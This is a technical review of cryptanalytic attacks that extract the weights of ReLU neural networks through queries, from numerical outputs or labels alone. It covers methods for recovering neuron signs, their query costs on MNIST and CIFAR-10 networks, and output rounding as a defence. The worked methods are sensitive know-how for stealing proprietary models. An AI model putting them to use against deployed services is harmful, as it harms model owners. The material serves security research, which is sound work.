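In the example, B has a critical point at (0.5, 1), where f is 8.5. B's weights are 2 and −1, so the attacker steps by (0.2, −0.1) to (0.7, 0.9). B's total rises from 0 to 0.5, which changes f by −1.0, and A's total falls from 2.5 to 2.4, which changes f by another −0.3, so f changes by −1.3 overall. A step the other way, to (0.3, 1.1), leaves B off, so f changes only by the 0.3 from A. The forward step causes the larger change, and B is active on that side.

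Other neurons' contributions can cause the attacker to pick the wrong sign for the target. Suppose A's outgoing weight is −6 instead of 3. On the forward step, B still contributes −1.0, but A now contributes +0.6, so f changes by only −0.4. On the backward step, B contributes nothing and A contributes −0.6. The larger change is now on the side where B is off, so the attacker gets B's sign wrong. This happens when the other neurons' combined contribution opposes the target's and is more than half as large, here 0.6 against 1.0.

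Another critical point may give the right answer. For example, B's crease also passes through (0, 0), where A is off. The same two steps from there change f by −1.0 and 0, so the larger change is on the correct side. The attack therefore counts each critical point as one vote and takes the majority. The votes vary more in a deep network than in this example, because each input puts the later layers into a different state, which changes how strongly and in which direction each neuron affects the output.

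The votes are noisy even under good conditions. In a layer of 256 neurons with random weights, the best step moves any other neuron's total only about 1/16 as far as the target's, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that the combined movement of the 255 other neurons is about as large as the target's. If the attacker controls only 68 independent directions instead of 256, their formula roughly halves the target's movement (√(68/256) ≈ 0.52) and leaves the other neurons' combined movement unchanged. They warn that small layers are harder, since two neurons are more likely to have similar weights when each has only a few.

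The last hidden layer has no later neurons to vary the votes, so the votes on a neuron with a small outgoing weight may be wrong at almost every point, however many the attacker tries. But each neuron's effect on the output is a fixed number in this layer, and the attacker can measure it from how sharply the output bends at a critical point, which doesn't depend on the neuron's sign. Only the signs and the output bias are then unknown, and the attacker can find them all at once by solving a system of equations.

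| Method for a layer of 256 neurons | Queries | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all combinations | proportional to the number of neurons, but 2^256 tests | nowhere in practice at this width |
| System of equations | 257 | first two hidden layers, or networks that halve at each layer |
| Neuron wiggle, 200 votes of 3 queries | 153,600 | most layers |
| Last-layer method | 1,025 | last hidden layer |

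These figures leave out the searches for critical points and the checks that no other neuron has switched during a step.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on their eight-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed every signature was already known, so the experiment tests only the recovery of neuron signs, not how hard it would be to obtain the weights.

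Solving the system of equations gave all the signs in the first two layers, in about 16 seconds per layer. The last-layer method found all 256 in the eighth. For comparison, Canales-Martínez and colleagues also ran the wiggle on every layer, and it got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, all on close votes. In the seventh layer, for example, some neurons had all 200 votes on one side, while one of the wrong signs won by 105 to 95. The researchers re-examined the least certain tenth of the neurons in each layer and expected that more critical points would correct the remaining errors.

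The paper's abstract gives a time of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, which is a projection from an average of about four minutes per neuron. If each core handled one neuron of a layer, eight layers would take about half an hour. A single core would need more than five days. Either is far faster than trying 2^256 combinations of signs for each layer, and this speedup removed the obstacle that had limited the 2020 attack to narrow layers. Whether the complete attack would now work on a network of this size depended on the signatures.

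### Fifteen votes instead of 200

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, put the signature and sign steps into one program and timed both. When they ran the two earlier programs separately, the signs still looked like the slow part, but much of that came from differences between the programs. The following times are for the second hidden layer of networks trained on random data:

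| Inputs and neurons per layer | Signatures | Signs, all combinations | Signs, 200 votes | Signs, 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-10-1 | 13 s | 86 s | 1.6 s | 0.12 s |
| 40-20-20-1 | 28 s | 194 s | 3.5 s | 0.28 s |
| 60-30-30-1 | 42 s | about 62 days (estimate) | 6.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 100-50-50-1 | 207 s | not attempted | 20 s | 1.8 s |

For the last column, Foerster and colleagues stop at 15 votes instead of 200. The winning side's share of the votes settles after about ten, and the number of correct signs hardly rises beyond 15.

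According to their abstract, sign recovery became up to 14.8 times faster. The largest speed-up in their results table is 16.4 times, for a network with five neurons per layer, where the time fell from 0.82 to 0.05 seconds. The whole attack became only about 1.2 times faster, because sign recovery already took up little of the total time. For the network with 50 neurons per layer, the total fell from 227 to 188 seconds. Cutting the votes saved 19 of those 39 seconds, and a better search for signatures saved the other 20.

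Skipping the extra digits of precision saved more time than speeding up sign recovery. In these ten networks, the 2020 attack's refinement step, which takes the weights from roughly 32-bit to 64-bit precision, used between 26% and 82% of the time spent recovering signatures. Without it, the whole attack ran between 1.4 and 6.6 times as fast as the earlier version. The sign step works even with weights rounded to 16 bits, so it doesn't need the refinement.

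Neuron signs also account for very few of the queries. In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, Foerster and colleagues needed an average of 4.17 million queries to recover the second hidden layer, or about 250 for each of its 16,512 parameters. They count five queries per vote, so 15 votes for each of the 128 neurons come to 9,600 queries. An attacker who didn't want the signs would therefore save only 0.23% of the total. Even with 200 votes per neuron, the signs would have taken about 3%.

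Recovering signatures takes up even more of the effort when the target has been trained on a real task. Foerster and colleagues also attacked networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, the third layer has 272 parameters, but a single run took 44 million queries and about 19 hours to recover its signatures. Recovering the neuron signs then took half a second. Signatures are slow to recover because training on real data tends to produce neurons that are rarely on, and the attacker must find inputs that turn on each neuron of the previous layer to complete a signature. The results also depend on luck. On that network's second layer, one run finished correctly in 54 seconds, while three others took more than 1,000 seconds each and got between four and ten neurons wrong.

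### What a wrong neuron sign does

Fifteen votes are enough for most neurons, but no number is enough for some, because voting works only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Foerster and colleagues found that this condition fails for neurons whose weights are close to those of other neurons in the layer, because any step that moves the target's total then moves the others too. They tested this explanation on two such neurons in an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 32 neurons each. A large majority of the wiggle's votes gave the right sign when they made a neuron's weights less like its neighbours', and the wrong sign when they made the weights more alike.

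In the trained networks, a clear majority of votes was a fairly good guide to a neuron's sign, but not proof of it. Correct signs usually had more than 75% of the votes, while wrong ones averaged 64%.

To find out how much a wrong sign matters, Foerster and colleagues flipped the signs of hard neurons in a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons each. With one wrong sign, the network's predictions matched the original's 94.5% of the time. With five, they matched 55% to 68% of the time, and with 28, 26.8% of the time. The caption to their graph confirms that the percentages measure this agreement, not the share of photographs classified correctly. An accuracy of 94.5% would also be unusually high, because plain fully connected networks usually classify only about 53% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

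Getting 0.5% of the network's 1,024 neuron signs wrong changed roughly a third to nearly half of its predictions. The experiment flipped only signs that are hard to find, so flipping the signs of randomly chosen neurons might change more or fewer predictions.

A wrong sign also stops the attack from going deeper. The attacker has to calculate the inputs to the next layer, and these are wrong if a neuron is on where it should be off. Foerster and colleagues found that a single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer. An attacker who wants more than one hidden layer therefore has to recover a layer's neuron signs before moving on to the next.

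Foerster and colleagues use this failure as a test. They pick out the neurons whose votes are split almost evenly and try recovering the next layer with every combination of their signs, in parallel. Wrong combinations eventually produce errors, and the attacker drops them. Five doubtful neurons require 32 attempts and ten require 1,024. They reported at most ten doubtful neurons in a layer, so they considered this manageable. But it brings back the exponential search on a smaller scale, and every attempt repeats the most demanding part of the attack.

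### Reaching the eighth layer

Even with the right signs, the attack failed to recover many signatures in deeper layers. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, Foerster and colleagues had recovered only 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer after 36 hours, and none in the eighth. *Navigating the Deep* attributes such failures to two faults in the signature step that get worse with depth.

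One fault is that a critical point often gives too few equations. Suppose three neurons are on in the previous layer, but only two in the layer before that. Every change to the input has to pass through those two neurons, so the attacker can't vary the three neurons' outputs independently and can't solve for the three weights attached to them. The 2020 attack picked one of the many possible solutions, which was usually wrong. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a correct signature.

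The remedy is to combine critical points before solving for the weights. Ignoring the unknown common factor, one point might show only that two weights add up to 5, and another point on the same neuron that the first is larger by 1. Neither equation is enough alone, but together they give weights of 3 and 2. *Navigating the Deep* combines pairs of points this way by intersecting their sets of possible solutions. It accepts a match only if there are more equations than unknowns, because equations from different neurons would then almost certainly have no common solution. This made at least 90% of the layer's critical points usable.

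The other fault is that the 2020 attack assumed critical points from deeper layers never produce matching signatures. Two such points can match if the neurons in between are on and off in the same pattern at both. The attacker then mistakes a neuron from a later layer for one in the current layer. To filter out such points, the improved attack predicts where a crease should continue if it belongs to the current layer, and queries up to 100 places along that path. If the crease has bent before reaching one of them, a neuron that the attacker hasn't recovered yet must have bent it, so the point comes from deeper in the network.

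False matches are rarer in wide networks, where two inputs seldom produce the same pattern. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, 189 groups contained more than two matching points, and only three of those groups came from the wrong layer. However, width makes computing time a problem, because the time needed to compare solution sets grows steeply with the number of points.

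For the neuron signs, *Navigating the Deep* combines the two earlier methods to avoid the search over doubtful neurons. The system of equations fails in deep layers because it has more unknowns than equations. The wiggle can remove some unknowns, since a neuron with a known sign that is off at the chosen input has an effect of zero. In a layer with 256 neurons and 68 independent equations, knowing 188 such neurons is enough to solve for the rest. The attack starts with the neurons whose votes were clearest, so it never has to rely on the close ones. It can also add equations from neighbouring inputs if all the later neurons stay in the same state. In some layers, this gives enough equations to make the wiggle unnecessary.

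In two comparisons, the combined method corrected every error that the wiggle made. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the wiggle found 44 of the 56 signs in layers two to eight, and the combined method found all 56. In the CIFAR-10 classifier with 256 neurons per layer, the wiggle made 15 mistakes and the combined method made none. The wiggle's error rate was much higher in the narrow network, which fits the earlier warning about small layers. Both comparisons are assisted experiments, because the program received the correct weights of all earlier layers.

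*Navigating the Deep* also reports complete black-box extractions of two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The attacker still knew the architecture, which the original procedure uses to decide when it has found every neuron in a layer. The attack recovered almost all the weights, and on 73% of the input space the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's.

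Recovering almost all the weights may cover only 73% of the input space, because a missing weight matters at every input where both neurons it connects are on. If each neuron were on half the time, independently of the others, one missing weight would affect a quarter of all inputs. The paper therefore measures coverage, the share of inputs at which no missing weight matters. This separates errors caused by missing weights from errors caused by imprecise ones. Outside the covered inputs, adding more digits to the recovered weights doesn't help.

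If two connected neurons are never on together for any input the attacker can use, the weight between them doesn't affect the output on those inputs, so no query attack limited to them can find its size or sign. This applies to all the weights leading out of a neuron that is always off. In the MNIST network, one of the eight neurons in the fourth layer never switched on, and it was the only one in that layer whose signature the attack couldn't find. A copy doesn't need such weights to behave like the original on those inputs, but an attacker who wanted a complete list of weight signs would have to leave these entries blank.

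## Experiments with labels only: why the same sign costs far more

With numerical outputs, an attacker can find a neuron's sign in about 75 queries (15 votes of five queries each). With labels only, an efficient recent method took about 1.4 million queries per sign in a test that counted real queries. Although a sign is only one bit and a ten-class label can carry up to 3.3 bits, the attacker needs the extra queries to measure slopes, which they can't read from labels and have to work out from the border between classes.

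### Measuring slopes at the border

The network from the first section has A = ReLU(x + 3y − 1), B = ReLU(2x − y) and f = 3A − 2B + 1. The attacker now learns only whether f is positive ("yes") or not ("no"). Where A is off and B is on, f = −4x + 2y + 1, and the border is the line where this equals zero. If the attacker starts on the border and raises y by 0.1, the answer is "yes". Bisection then shows that raising x by 0.05 turns the answer back to "no". One unit of x therefore has twice the effect of one unit of y, in the opposite direction.

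This gives the ratio of the two slopes, −4 to 2. Drawn as an arrow, (−4, 2) is perpendicular to the border and is called a normal. Labels reveal its direction but not its length, because doubling f would double the length without changing any label.

At the dual point (5/14, 3/14), A switches on and the border turns. The border's normal is (−4, 2) on one side and (−1, 11) on the other. The difference is (3, 9), which is A's weights multiplied by 3. An attacker with numerical outputs could do this subtraction and read off the signature, but an attacker with only labels can't, because they don't know the lengths of the two normals.

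Carlini and colleagues use the positions of the bends instead. With three inputs, the border consists of flat panels that meet along straight folds. Each fold lies within the crease of the neuron that causes it, and a first-layer neuron's crease is a plane. One fold isn't enough to identify that plane because many planes contain it, but only one plane can contain two different folds, so two dual points on different folds of the same neuron can determine its crease and signature. The attack collects many dual points, tests which fit on a common crease, and calculates a signature from each group. For deeper layers, the attacker first computes the outputs of the layers before the target, because the target layer's creases are flat in terms of those outputs.

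Collecting this information takes many queries. With 3,072 inputs, one normal requires 3,071 bisections, and every dual point has two normals.

### From four neurons to 832

Earlier papers on extraction had described label-only access as a defence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first attack that can in theory recover a whole ReLU network from labels alone, up to one positive scaling factor on its output. The attack works only for networks with a single output and yes/no answers, and the attacker has to know the architecture.

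A network with n neurons has up to 2^n combinations of on and off states, each with its own linear formula. Chen and colleagues found that n + 1 particular combinations reveal all the weights, but an attacker who measures a piece of the border between labels doesn't know which neurons are on there. The computing time grows like n × 2^(n² + n + k), where k is the number of hidden layers. Writing down n states for each of n + 1 combinations takes n² + n bits, which matches the exponent and suggests that most of the time is spent guessing the combinations. With one hidden layer, the formula gives about 8.4 million steps for four neurons and 2.6 × 10^34 for ten.

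The number of queries grows like d × 2^n × log₂(1/ε) for d inputs, n neurons and a precision of ε. It doubles with every added neuron, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as polynomial. Chen and colleagues mention recovering only a few bits of each parameter, but remark that a large network would still have many unknown bits. Their formulas also suggest that the savings would be limited, because precision enters only through log₂(1/ε). Going from 32 bits to one could reduce the queries by a factor of 32 at most, and the computing time would stay the same.

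The attack extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. According to Carlini and colleagues, none of these networks had more than four neurons. A network with four neurons needs about 25,000 inputs per neuron to have 100,000 weights.

Carlini and colleagues' attack takes polynomial time because it recovers one layer at a time and finds each neuron's sign separately. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a fourth of 64, for a total of 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They estimate that the earlier attack would have needed 2^256 steps on this network. Tang and colleagues report an estimated time of 8.5 hours for finding the signs on a 256-core server handling 64 neurons at once. However, the experiment that tested the sign step was assisted.

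### Walking until a later neuron switches

Carlini and colleagues' sign step adapts the idea behind the neuron wiggle. A neuron passes changes on to later layers only on its active side, so the totals of later neurons tend to change faster there. The attacker can't see these totals, but the border bends where one of them reaches zero.

The attacker starts at a dual point of the target neuron, moves along the border in the direction that changes the target's total the most, and measures the distance to the first bend caused by a later neuron. The attacker then does the same on the other side and votes for the side with the shorter distance. Suppose a later neuron switches when its total has changed by 6. If that total changes by 3 per step on the active side and by 2 on the other, the bend is two steps away on the active side and three on the other.

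Neurons in the target layer and earlier layers also bend the border. The attacker can recognize these bends, but has to measure a new normal after each one before continuing along the border. In another assisted experiment, Tang and colleagues ran the method on a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture as Carlini and colleagues', using 1,000 dual points for each of ten neurons per layer.

| Hidden layer | Bends from known layers, per dual point | Dual points that gave a vote | Correct votes |
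|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.7% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 94.7% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 3.2% | 52.8% |

In the fourth layer, finding 12.5 new normals for a single dual point would take about 38,000 bisections, and 97% of the dual points gave no vote. The last hidden layer is especially difficult because there are no later neurons to cause a bend, so the attacker has to walk until the border meets another class's border, which may be much further away.

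Even a successful walk gives only weak evidence of the sign. The method assumes that the target makes later neurons' totals change faster on its active side, and that faster changes lead to an earlier switch. The first assumption can fail because the step also moves other neurons in the target's layer. The second can fail because a later neuron on the inactive side may already be close to switching.

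The black-box run that Carlini and colleagues added later avoided these problems because of how its target was designed. Ito and colleagues describe the target as a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with perpendicular weight vectors within each layer and biases that keep each neuron on for about half of the sampled inputs. Trained networks don't have this structure. The attack looks for dual points where all the earlier neurons are on. Walking on the inactive side then leaves the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches. If a later neuron switches first, that side must be the active one.

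### Comparing the two normals

Tang and colleagues found a way to get a vote without walking, by comparing the lengths of the normals on the two sides of a dual point. At A's dual point, the normal is (−4, 2) where A is off and (−1, 11) where A is on, with lengths of about 4.5 and 11.0. The normal on the active side tends to be longer because it is the other normal plus the target's own contribution, here (3, 9).

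Labels don't reveal these lengths, but the attacker can compare angles instead. The two normals differ only along the direction of A's weights, (1, 3). They extend 0.6 and 10.1 units in this direction and both extend 4.4 units at right angles to it, so the longer normal lies closer to the line through A's weights. The cosine of its angle with that line is 0.92, against 0.14 for the shorter normal, where 1 would mean parallel and 0 perpendicular. The attacker knows the line from the signature, so in the method called Normal Alignment, the attacker casts a vote for the side with the larger cosine, ignoring the cosine's sign.

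The vote is wrong if the target's contribution opposes the other neurons' contribution and is less than twice as large as theirs along this line. For example, if A's outgoing weight were −0.2 instead of 3, the normal on the active side would be (−4.2, 1.4). This is perpendicular to A's weights and slightly shorter than (−4, 2), so the vote would go to the inactive side. The wiggle fails under the same condition because it also relies on comparing these two contributions, using the outputs.

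In deeper layers, the attacker can vary the inputs of the target layer in only some directions, so Tang and colleagues compare the parts of the normals that lie in those directions. They also derive a formula for the chance of a correct vote:

½ + (1/π) × arcsin(s / √(s² + 4τ))

Here s is the squared length of the target's weight vector, and τ is the sum of the squared dot products between that vector and the weight vector of each other active neuron. τ measures how much the other neurons' weights overlap with the target's. The vote is always right when there is no overlap (τ = 0) and right 65% of the time when τ = s².

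The formula assumes that each neuron's effect on the difference between the two class scores is random and follows a bell curve centred on zero. In assisted tests on four CIFAR-10 networks with three hidden layers, it predicted an average accuracy of 66.0%, and the observed accuracy was 70.1%. With 200 votes per neuron, the method found 1,417 of 1,440 signs.

Tang and colleagues then compared the two methods on a network with 320 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 64 pixels. This test used real queries to measure the normals. With 200 dual points per neuron, 68.74% of the Normal Alignment votes were correct, compared with 60.89% of the walking votes. The comparison put walking at a disadvantage because the program discarded a dual point whenever a neuron from a known layer interrupted the walk. In the last hidden layer, even 1,000 dual points gave only about two walking votes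 per neuron. One neuron had two votes, both wrong, so walking gave it the wrong sign with 100% confidence.

### What 200 votes are worth

If votes were independent and each had a 53% chance of being right, a majority of 200 would pick the wrong sign about 20% of the time, counting half of the ties as errors. At 69%, it would pick the wrong sign about once in 80 million tries. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,560 independent votes are enough to get the sign right 99% of the time at 53%, and about 64 are enough at 69%.

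The votes in these experiments were not independent in this way. Normal Alignment got 13 of the 320 signs in the MNIST network wrong, although independent votes that were each correct 69% of the time would almost never produce even one wrong sign. The clearest case comes from an assisted test on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. About 70% of all votes in the sixth layer were correct, so a neuron should have had around 60 wrong votes out of 200, but one neuron had 128.

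Votes on the same neuron involve the same weights and the same neighbouring neurons, so whatever makes one vote wrong can make many others wrong too. Tang and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this. It assumes that the neurons' effects are random and average out to zero, so it never gives a value below 50%. For the neuron with 128 wrong votes, more votes of the same kind would probably have made the attacker more certain of the wrong sign.

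Additional votes also improved walking less than they would have if they were independent. In the seventh layer of the same network, 200 dual points per neuron left 16 of 64 signs wrong, close to the 14 expected from independent votes. With 1,000 dual points, 10 were still wrong, compared with an expected three or four.

### Equations along the border

Because more votes may not correct an error, Tang and colleagues combine the votes with equations. They build on a label-only version of the system-of-equations method by Canales-Martínez and Santos. Along the border between two classes, their scores stay equal, so the effects of all the neurons on the difference between the scores must cancel out.

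In the example, the attacker can move along the border from (0.25, 0) by raising x by 0.05 and y by 0.1. This raises A's total by 0.35 and leaves B's unchanged. If a and b are the two neurons' effects on f, then 0.35a + 0b = 0, so a = 0 and A is off. A's true total at (0.25, 0) is −0.75. An attacker with the wrong sign would calculate 0.75. A neuron with a positive total can't be off, so the attacker would flip the sign.

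A layer of n neurons needs n − 1 independent equations, and deep layers often don't provide that many. As in *Navigating the Deep*, the combined method removes neurons that are off according to the most confident votes, and adds equations from other places where the target and later layers are in the same state. Here, those places are on the border.

On the eight-layer network, Normal Alignment alone found 495 of the 512 signs, and the combined method found all 512. Walking found 470 with five times as many dual points, but only 469 when Tang and colleagues combined it with equations. The equations corrected every error in the fourth and sixth layers, but in the eighth they reduced the correct signs from 47 to 40. If a confident vote is wrong, the method may remove a neuron that is on, and the remaining equations then give the wrong solution.

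In the eighth layer, one of the signs that walking recovered incorrectly had the 13th most confident vote out of 64. To correct it by searching through the doubtful signs, as Foerster and colleagues suggested, an attacker would have to include the 52 least certain ones, which gives 2^52 combinations.

The combined method also found all 832 signs in a network with the architecture that Carlini and colleagues attacked. The run took 1 hour 43 minutes on an eight-core processor, but the program calculated the normals exactly from the weights.

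### The spread of the cosines

Ito and colleagues use the same angles differently. On the inactive side, the normal is a mixture of other neurons' weights. If those weights point in many different directions, the mixture is nearly perpendicular to the target's weights, so the cosine stays close to zero. On the active side, the normal also contains the target's own weights, multiplied by an effect that may be positive or negative. Across many dual points, the cosines on this side should therefore spread further from zero in both directions.

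The method squares the cosine on each side, subtracts one square from the other, and averages the difference over all the dual points. This gives larger differences more weight, whereas Normal Alignment counts each difference as one vote, based only on its sign.

The simplest version fails in deeper layers because earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others. Ito and colleagues undo this distortion by expressing the normals in terms of the target layer's inputs. Training can cause another problem by giving several neurons similar weights. The normal on the inactive side then already points partly along the target neuron's weights, and its cosines also vary widely.

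To correct for this, the method gives less weight to directions that many neurons share. The correction doesn't require knowing any signs, because reversing a neuron's weights leaves them along the same line. In a layer of 128 neurons with half of them on, the cosines should typically be about 0.12 on the inactive side and 0.22 on the active side. Ito and colleagues estimate that 45 dual points are then enough for a clear result.

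They tested the method on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 dual points per neuron, it found 506 of the 510 signs in layers two to five, not counting two neurons that never switched. The four errors all had low confidence. Walking found 337 signs with the same dual points. In this assisted experiment, the program received exact signatures and the exact weights of all earlier layers. Tang and colleagues used different networks, so the scores don't show which team's method is better.

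A further check corrected the four errors. Once the attacker knows which neurons are off at a dual point, the remaining neurons other than the target may be too few for their weights to combine into every possible normal. The normal on the target's inactive side must be a combination of those weights, but the normal on its active side usually isn't. In the example, (−4, 2) is −2 times B's weights, while (−1, 11) is not a multiple of them, so A must be off on the side where the normal is (−4, 2). The check needs only one dual point. In the first layer it works without any known signs, because the weights of the 127 other neurons can't span the 784-dimensional input space.

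### What one sign costs

Tang and colleagues report the following totals for the methods that combine votes with equations. The last column shows each total divided by the number of neurons.

| Network and source of the votes | Dual points per neuron | Correct signs | Queries | Queries per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Normal Alignment | 200 | 320 of 320 | 439 million (counted) | 1.4 million |
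| MNIST, walking | 1,000 | 296 of 320 | 1.8 billion (counted) | 5.7 million |
| CIFAR-10, Normal Alignment | 200 | 512 of 512 | 2.3 billion (estimate) | 4.6 million |
| CIFAR-10, walking | 1,000 | 469 of 512 | 48 billion (estimate) | 94 million |

The CIFAR-10 figures are estimates because the program calculated the normals from the weights instead of measuring them. The totals all exclude the search for dual points, which Tang and colleagues assume the attacker has already done to recover the signatures.

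Measuring normals can account for nearly all of the first total, 1.4 million queries. With 64 inputs, a normal has 63 ratios. To recover one sign, the attacker measures two normals at each of 200 dual points, or 25,200 ratios. That is about 54 queries per ratio, roughly what a bisection needs to reach nearly the full precision of 64-bit arithmetic.

A vote depends only on which of two cosines is larger, so rougher normals might often give the same result with fewer queries. Tang and colleagues tested only normals that they measured this precisely or calculated exactly. An attacker may also have measured many of the same normals already while recovering the signatures, which would make the figure of 1.4 million too high. The figure doesn't include the queries needed to find the dual points, so it is too low for an attacker who still has to find them.

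### Neurons that almost never switch off

All three sign methods need dual points, and a neuron has a dual point only where it switches. Carlini and colleagues' argument that extraction takes polynomial time assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. In experiments on trained networks, they found neurons whose state stayed the same over many queries, and they conclude that the number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch can grow exponentially with depth.

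A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so it doesn't hinder the attack. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. If the attacker leaves out even one, the calculated inputs to the next layer are wrong, which can stop the attack.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, works because an always-on ReLU leaves its total unchanged. Suppose a neuron P computes 2x + y + 5, where x and y are outputs of the previous layer. These are never negative, so P is always on. If a neuron in the next layer has the total 3P − 4q + 1, where q is another neuron's output, that total equals 6x + 3y − 4q + 16. The attacker can measure these combined weights, up to a common factor, at dual points of the next-layer neuron, without seeing P switch.

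With one always-on neuron, the attacker can still recover P's weights up to a factor from the ratio of 6 to 3. If a layer has several, their contributions add up, and many different sets of weights give the same sums. The attacker can still build a working copy, but may never learn the signs of the individual weights. The copy gives wrong answers on any input where one of these neurons switches off, though Ito and colleagues expect such inputs to be extremely rare.

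The method therefore gives up exact recovery to keep the number of queries manageable. It's unclear how often attackers will need it for always-on neurons. Ito and colleagues found none in the four small networks they extracted in 2026.

### A complete extraction from labels

Ito and colleagues believe their attack on those four networks is the first complete black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels. Each network had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Two were trained on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with images of clothing.

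| Network | Dual points | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The networks have only about 14,000 parameters each, so the attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter with four hidden layers and 7.5 million with six. It used almost all of these queries to collect dual points and their normals.

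Grouping the dual points was harder than in the assisted tests. Seen from a middle layer, several dual points may lie on the same flat piece of the border, and the attack can then mistake the border's normal for a neuron's signature. This error doesn't occur with numerical outputs. Ito and colleagues reject a candidate if it lines up with one of the measured normals at nearly every dual point in its group. They also use cross-layer extraction to fill in weights that the target's own dual points can't reveal.

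The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The agreement figures come from Gaussian inputs, which are random noise drawn from a bell curve and don't look like images of digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost always off for noise could be on more often for real images, so agreement on real images might be lower.

Ito and colleagues correctly say that their sign step needs no additional queries, since it uses only the dual points and normals that the attack has already collected to recover the signatures. In the networks with four hidden layers, 20,000 dual points average about 310 for each of the 64 hidden neurons, well above the 50 used in the assisted test. The attack first fixes the signs with the clearest evidence and uses them to help determine the others. It then checks whether each measured normal is a combination of the weights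 of the neurons that should be on, and flips signs when that reduces the number of mismatches.

But an attacker who wanted only the neuron signs would still have to find the dual points and recover the signatures first. For the MNIST network with four hidden layers, that takes the same 5.3 billion queries. Skipping the signs wouldn't help either, because the sign step took no queries and only 1 minute 44 seconds of computing time on that network, and the attack couldn't recover the layers after the first without it.

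## Experiments that limit precision: rounded answers, coarse weights and growing errors

Attacks that rely only on output labels use most of their queries to measure the border between classes to many decimal places. An attacker who measured fewer digits would save queries, but a later step may need the missing digits.

An attack can lose precision in four places: the weights the owner stores, the answers the service returns, the attacker's arithmetic, and the weights the attacker recovers. Researchers measure all four in bits, but the same number of bits can have very different effects in different places. In published tests, an attack still worked when the owner rounded the weights to 16 bits, but failed when the service rounded its answers to 16 bits. Attackers could also find neuron signs while keeping only 16 bits of each recovered weight. They usually calculate in 64-bit arithmetic,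 and even that can be too coarse for a deep network.

### Rounded answers

A simple defence is to round every answer before returning it. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 student project for an MIT course. Their networks were small, with one or two hidden layers. The students trained most of them three times from different random seeds, briefly and on random data.

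With N bits, the service rounds to the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N). For 32 bits, this step is about 4.7 × 10^−10, which is finer than the spacing between ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1. Those are about 1.2 × 10^−7 apart, which corresponds to 24 bits on this scale.

The 2020 attack of Carlini and colleagues succeeded in 8 of 9 runs with 64-bit answers. With 32-bit answers it failed in all nine, and it also failed in every run at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average, so customers would hardly notice. (The paper describes this as less than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, but that error is about a million times smaller.)

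The attack fails because it compares outputs at inputs that are very close together. Noman and colleagues put these output differences at about 10^−11, roughly 1/47 of the rounding step. Most pairs of outputs this close round to the same number, so the measured difference is zero. Occasionally the two outputs fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and the measured difference is a full rounding step, about 47 times too large.

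Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the signal as 10^−6, which is about 2,000 rounding steps. Even a signal of that size would probably be too small. The measurement combines four answers, each off by up to half a step, so the total error can reach two steps, or about 0.1% of the signal. According to Foerster and colleagues, the 2020 attack matches signatures to within about 10^−5. With errors of 0.1%, the attack could fail to recognize that two critical points belong to the same neuron.

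Limited precision should also make the neuron wiggle less reliable. Foerster and colleagues report that a correct wiggle typically changes the output by about 10^−9, or two steps of 32-bit rounding, so an error of one step could determine which side appears to change more.

Rounding the stored weights leaves all these differences intact. The network still computes at full precision, and its output still consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The attack recovers the rounded weights, which are the ones the service uses. In the students' test, the attack worked almost perfectly with weights rounded to 16 bits and broke down at 8. This result suggests that the attack mainly needs high-precision answers, although Foerster and colleagues list high-precision weights among its requirements.

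### Measuring slopes with larger steps

Noman and colleagues then designed an attack for rounded answers that measures slopes over much larger distances. The network from the first section, with A = ReLU(x + 3y − 1), B = ReLU(2x − y) and f = 3A − 2B + 1, shows why this helps. Along the line y = 1, f rises with slope 3 from x = −2 to x = 0.5. Suppose the service rounds f to the nearest 0.01 and the attacker wants the slope at x = 0. The attacker queries the points a distance R to either side, subtracts the left answer from the right, and divides by 2R.

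| R | Rounded answers | Estimated slope | Largest possible rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.00 and 7.00 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.048 | 7.14 and 6.86 | 2.917 | 0.104 |
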